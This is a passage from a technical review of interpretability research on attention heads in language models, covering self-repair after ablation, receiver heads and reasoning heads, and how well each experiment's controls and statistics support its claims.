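Other heads also compensate for removed ones, which is called self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "John gave a drink to Mary", where the model has to predict the last name. "Name mover" heads attend to the right name and raise its score. When three of them were ablated, two "negative heads" accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Negative heads normally lower the score of a name that the model already favours, so they suppress the name less when the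 name movers are gone. "Backup heads" work differently. The name movers' output normally makes them attend less to the name, and without it they attend to the name more and raise its score.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works much as it does in negative heads. On this account, the later component was opposing the signal all along, and the ablation only releases it. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the strength of that signal, $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later component $r$ supported the correct verdict:

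$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3, the component lowers support for the correct verdict by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 when the signal is removed. From an ablation alone, the component would look like a backup that had switched on.

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven of ten heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit also followed the law, all as counterweights. The straight line is good evidence against a switch, because a switch's response would stay flat until the signal fell below some level. But the researchers chose the 81 components because their weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation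 to rescaling. Rushing and Nanda's figure is 30%, but for different models and a different task.

Whichever account is right, a small drop after an ablation is weak evidence that a head carries little.

### Redirecting a head without removing it

In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had found attending from verbs to their subjects. They gave the model "The woman by the window is" and forced these heads to attend only to "window" at the verb. If the model relies on the heads to identify the subject, it should start to prefer "dusty" over "amused" as the next word.

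Their measure places the full sentence between two simpler ones:

$$\sigma=\frac{P(\text{amused}\mid\text{full})-P(\text{amused}\mid\text{window})}{P(\text{amused}\mid\text{woman})-P(\text{amused}\mid\text{window})}$$

Each $P$ is the probability of "amused" when the only alternative is "dusty". The last two come from "The window is" and "The woman is". A value of 1 means the model treats the woman as the subject, and 0 means it treats the window as the subject.

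Across 48 sentences written to this pattern, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly identified who was amused. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12.32% of simulations, which is above the researchers' 5% cutoff for calling the syntax heads special. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.46%, narrowly below the cutoff.

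Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the model carry the same information, or that the heads' attention is left over from earlier in training, when it mattered. A head that reads only "window" could also still pick up some information about the woman, because "window" comes after "woman" and its vector may already contain that information.

The same intervention would suit receiver heads. A researcher could force them to attend to an ordinary calculation instead of a plan and see whether the model still follows the plan. Because the heads would stay active, this would avoid some of the general damage that deleting them causes.

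### Ablating receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues ablated receiver heads in a 14-billion-parameter model, removing the 128, 256 or 512 heads with the highest kurtosis out of 1,920. As controls, they ablated the same number of other heads in each layer, which matters because receiver heads in this model cluster in the later layers. They chose 32 MATH problems that the model solved between 10% and 90% of the time and ran it 16 times on each. They counted a trace as wrong if it hadn't reached an answer after 16,384 tokens.

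| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 128 | No significant drop | No significant drop |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference at 512 heads is statistically significant (p = 0.02). It remains when unfinished traces are excluded (29% against 39%), so traces that reach the length limit don't fully explain it.

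However, most of the loss came from removing so many heads from those layers, whether or not they were receiver heads. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered performance by 36.4 percentage points, and removing 512 control heads lowered it by 26.8, about three-quarters as much. Only the remaining 9.6 points can be attributed in this experiment to receiver heads specifically.

That supports the modest claim that the quarter of heads with the most sharply concentrated attention matter somewhat more than their neighbours. It provides little evidence about the 16 heads on which most of the findings on broadcasting sentences are based. Those 16 make up 3% of the 512 heads, and removing them along with 112 others had no significant effect. The test could have missed a moderate effect, because the 95% interval for the baseline alone runs from 56.0% to 72.1%.

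The p-value of 0.02 also deserves some caution, because the researchers tried three group sizes and a simple correction for three tests would raise it to 0.06. Their test compares results across problems, so it doesn't show how much the gap would change with a different random set of controls. In *HeadMem*'s experiments, a few random sets did as much harm as the retrieval heads.

However, the receiver heads and the controls overlapped in some late layers, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. More than half of the heads in those layers belonged to the top 512, so there weren't enough others to serve as controls. The researchers used the heads with the lowest kurtosis there, even though some were also receiver heads. If 60% of a layer's heads are receiver heads, at least 20% of the layer's heads have to be in both groups.

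Bogdan and colleagues suggest that so many heads had to be removed because a long trace gives the model many chances to correct errors and compensate. For example, a model that uses its plan incorrectly at sentence 40 can correct the error at sentence 60. This is plausible, and later layers could compensate as well. But the model can also compensate for missing control heads, so compensation explains the small gap between the groups only if the model compensates better for missing receiver heads.

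Matching by layer still leaves other differences between the groups. Heads with sharply peaked attention might write larger vectors, so removing them would do more damage regardless of what they attend to. Controls matched on value-weighted contribution would test this. A researcher could also keep the text of a trace fixed and measure the log-probability of each later sentence. This would detect small effects and prevent the model from compensating for the missing heads by generating different text.

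A small follow-up on one MATH problem tested whether ablating receiver heads affects some kinds of sentence more than others. It ablated 20 receiver heads in the same 14-billion-parameter model and in a Llama reasoning model, and estimated sentence importance from only 12 continuations. Plans became more important to the answer and calculations less important, whereas ablating 20 random heads made nearly every kind of sentence less important. If receiver heads carried the influence of plans, ablating them should have made plans less important. But with 12 continuations, a single changed answer moves accuracy by 8 percentage points, so this result is hardly evidence either way. In Qwen3-14B, ablating receiver heads had no significant effect.

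### Heads that appear during reasoning training

Another way to choose heads is to compare a model before and after it learns to reason. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) traced the active heads in each version and used the term "emergent reasoning heads" for those found only in the later version.

They find the active heads by using gradients to estimate how much the output would change if the signal along each connection came from a different text. They keep the strongest connections as a "circuit". For the reasoning model, the main text contains the opening of its own answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the comparison text contains the base model's opening, such as "To determine the molecular". These openings differ partly in style, so some of the heads they find may help the model sound like a reasoning model.

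The researchers then zeroed about five to ten heads at a time in two DeepSeek reasoning models. They tested the reasoning heads, heads found only in the base model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Heads zeroed | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPQA | AMC |
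|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Reasoning | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Base model | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | Trivia | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Reasoning | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Base model | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | Trivia | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The small model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the reasoning heads matter, is therefore only one problem, while the drop on AIME'25 is three.

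The trivia heads are a bigger problem for this interpretation. Removing them from the small model reduced every score to zero. Random guessing on GPQA's four-way multiple-choice questions would score 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. Removing the heads picked for general knowledge lowered mathematics scores far more than removing the heads picked for reasoning, so a collapse in the score isn't enough to identify a reasoning head.

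In the 7B model, removing any of the three groups raised the AIME'24 score by three or four problems. With 30 problems and a score near 40%, a single score can have a standard error of up to about 9 points from chance, so removing these heads had no clear effect.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small Qwen mathematics model on worked solutions. Zeroing about ten of the heads that emerged in its middle and late layers often brought scores close to zero. A matched control would make this result more convincing, given the results for the trivia heads.

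Reinforcement learning produced a smaller and less stable set of heads, which appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated. Halving the output of one such set in the original model lowered its AIME'24 score from 13.3 to 3.3, but raised its MATH score by 7 points and its AMC score by 3.6. This suggests that a head can help with some kinds of problems and hinder others.

Qwen3-8B can answer with its thinking mode on or off, and Park and colleagues found no heads that were active only when it was on. Turning it off activated many extra heads. Zeroing some of these raised the thinking-off score on AIME'24 from 30.0 to 36.6 and on GPQA from 44.9 to 49.4, but lowered it on AMC from 67.4 to 61.4. When the model could make up to 64 attempts at each AIME'24 problem, it did slightly better with all heads intact. The researchers think the extra heads let it explore more approaches. This is a reasonable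 guess, but they didn't test it directly.

### Patching heads across a whole trace

Dura and colleagues combined patching with ablation in their small Qwen model, so they could test whether heads that can shift an answer are also heads that the model needs. Patching usually targets one position, but a reasoning trace spreads its work over many. Their method, sequential activation patching, tries every token in turn:

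1. The model solves a word problem with written reasoning, and the researchers save every head's output at every reasoning token.
2. The model then answers the same problem directly. Just after "The answer is", the researchers replace one head's output with the saved output from one reasoning token, and repeat this for every combination of head and token.
3. They average the effects over tokens of the same grammatical type, such as numbers or verbs, because single tokens give noisy results.
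4. They take the three most effective heads for each type, remove duplicates and patch the whole set at once.

One of their two measures is the share of the gap in confidence that a patch closes:

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{M_{\text{patch}}-M_{\text{direct}}}{M_{\text{reasoning}}-M_{\text{direct}}}$$

Here $M$ is the correct token's score minus that of its strongest rival. If $M$ is −2 in the direct answer, 3 after reasoning and 0 after the patch, the patch closes 40% of the gap. The other measure compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

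The researchers then zeroed the chosen heads. The table shows accuracy on 32 problems for heads chosen by the second measure. In the last column, the model sees only the equation, such as "14 + 312 =".

| How the heads were chosen | With reasoning | Direct answer | Equation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Patches from the same problem | 0.0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Patches from another problem | 9.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
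| Patches of random numbers | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| At random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

Removing the heads cut accuracy from 65.6% to zero, and they clearly matter more than random heads. The heads chosen by inserting random numbers are a stricter control, because that procedure finds heads the model is sensitive to regardless of what information they carry. Zeroing those heads cut accuracy to 12.5%, or four of 32 problems, so most of the collapse may reflect sensitivity to disturbance in general.

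The heads aren't specific to written reasoning either, since the model also lost most of its ability to do bare sums. Some answers were wrong because the model dropped the phrase "The answer is" or mixed in material from the worked example in the prompt. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning along with other things. The model they studied writes out steps when prompted but has had no special training to reason.

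### Finding heads that need the full cache

Deleting a head removes everything it does, including work on the last few words. To learn whether a head carries information across a long trace, it makes more sense to leave it running and take away only the distant text. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, do this with a method called RLKV (a different Du from the one who measured advantage). They use reinforcement learning to find the heads that need the full KV cache:

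1. Each head gets a gate $\alpha$ that mixes full attention with attention to only the first and latest tokens, as in *DuoAttention*.
2. With the model's own weights frozen, the model writes four complete answers to each mathematics problem under the current gates.
3. Correct answers earn a reward, and GRPO adjusts the gates to make such answers more likely.
4. A penalty on the average gate pushes all of them towards zero, so a gate stays high only if lowering it costs correct answers.
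5. After training, the heads with the highest gates keep their full cache. The others keep only the first 16 tokens and the latest 64.

The fourth step can go badly wrong. As the gates fall, the model gets fewer answers right, the reward gives less guidance, and the penalty drives the gates down further until the model can't recover. The researchers prevent this by training on problems that the model can already solve and by tying the penalty's weight $\beta$ to the average reward $\bar r$:

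$$\beta'=\begin{cases}\beta\,(e^{\bar r}-1)&\text{if }\bar r>\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5, the penalty is at about full strength for an average reward of 0.7, at 73% for 0.55, and zero for 0.5 or below.

*DuoAttention* trains its gates on existing text, where an error at one token can't affect the next. RLKV has the model generate its own trace, so a small loss of information can grow into a wrong answer, as it would in use. RLKV also restricts many heads at once. If either of two heads can do a job, the penalty can lower one gate as long as the other stays high. The heads it selects are therefore sufficient together, but a different training run might select a different set.

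Du and colleagues call the heads with high gates reasoning-critical, though each gate controls a set of stored keys and values that four heads share in Llama and seven share in Qwen-2.5-7B. Restricting these heads first made DeepSeek's reasoning versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B lose accuracy much faster than first restricting *DuoAttention*'s retrieval heads or random heads. Qwen-3-4B-Thinking was about equally sensitive to restricting the reasoning-critical heads and the retrieval heads.

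The models also failed differently depending on which heads were restricted. Restricting retrieval heads mostly produced overlong traces, which stayed fluent but ran out of space before reaching an answer. Restricting reasoning-critical heads mostly produced repetition and wrong answers. For example, one model repeatedly wrote that 1111 is 7 × 11 × 13, which is actually 1,001. The pattern didn't hold for Qwen-3-4B-Thinking on two of the test sets under the heaviest restriction. The types of failure overlap, because a model stuck in a loop will also run out of space.

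LongReason is a test far from RLKV's training conditions. It hides the information for a reasoning problem in inputs of about 64,000 tokens, while the training traces were at most 8,000 tokens long. The table shows accuracy on 400 questions when different methods, including KVZip, choose which heads keep the full cache.

| Model and method | 20% restricted | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
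| Llama-3.1-8B-R1 (49.25 unrestricted) | | | | |
| *DuoAttention* | 49.5 | 48.75 | 35.25 | 1.5 |
| KVZip | 48.0 | 49.0 | 36.0 | 4.75 |
| RLKV | 50.5 | 52.5 | 45.25 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking (70.25 unrestricted) | | | | |
| *DuoAttention* | 69.75 | 63.25 | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| KVZip | 71.25 | 67.25 | 53.0 | 0.25 |
| RLKV | 68.5 | 68.25 | 58.25 | 3.0 |

With 60% of the heads restricted, RLKV leads *DuoAttention* by 10 points in Llama, or 40 questions, which is well beyond chance. This is striking because retrieval heads are supposed to find facts in a long input. In Qwen the lead is 2.75 points, or 11 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The claim that reasoning-critical heads are distinct from retrieval heads therefore depends mainly on results from the two DeepSeek models.

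The two groups of heads differ partly because *DuoAttention* trains its gates on passkeys and RLKV trains its gates on mathematics problems. Some of RLKV's advantage on reasoning tasks may therefore come from training on reasoning. Running *DuoAttention*'s procedure on reasoning traces would separate the effect of the training data from the effect of letting the model write its own text.

It is also uncertain how far back these heads need to attend. On Math500, a set of competition problems, restricting 60% of the heads cut the Llama model's accuracy from 80.8% to 75.0%. When the restricted heads kept the first 32 tokens and the latest 128, accuracy was 80.4%. The extra tokens amount to only two or three sentences of average length in Bogdan and colleagues' traces. Much of the apparent need for a full cache at that level of restriction was therefore a need for text just outside the smaller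 window.

With 80% restricted, the same change raised accuracy from 40.6% to 55.6%, and keeping the first 64 and the latest 256 tokens raised it to 64.6%. The remaining loss of 16 points is better evidence that some of these heads carry information from much earlier in the trace.
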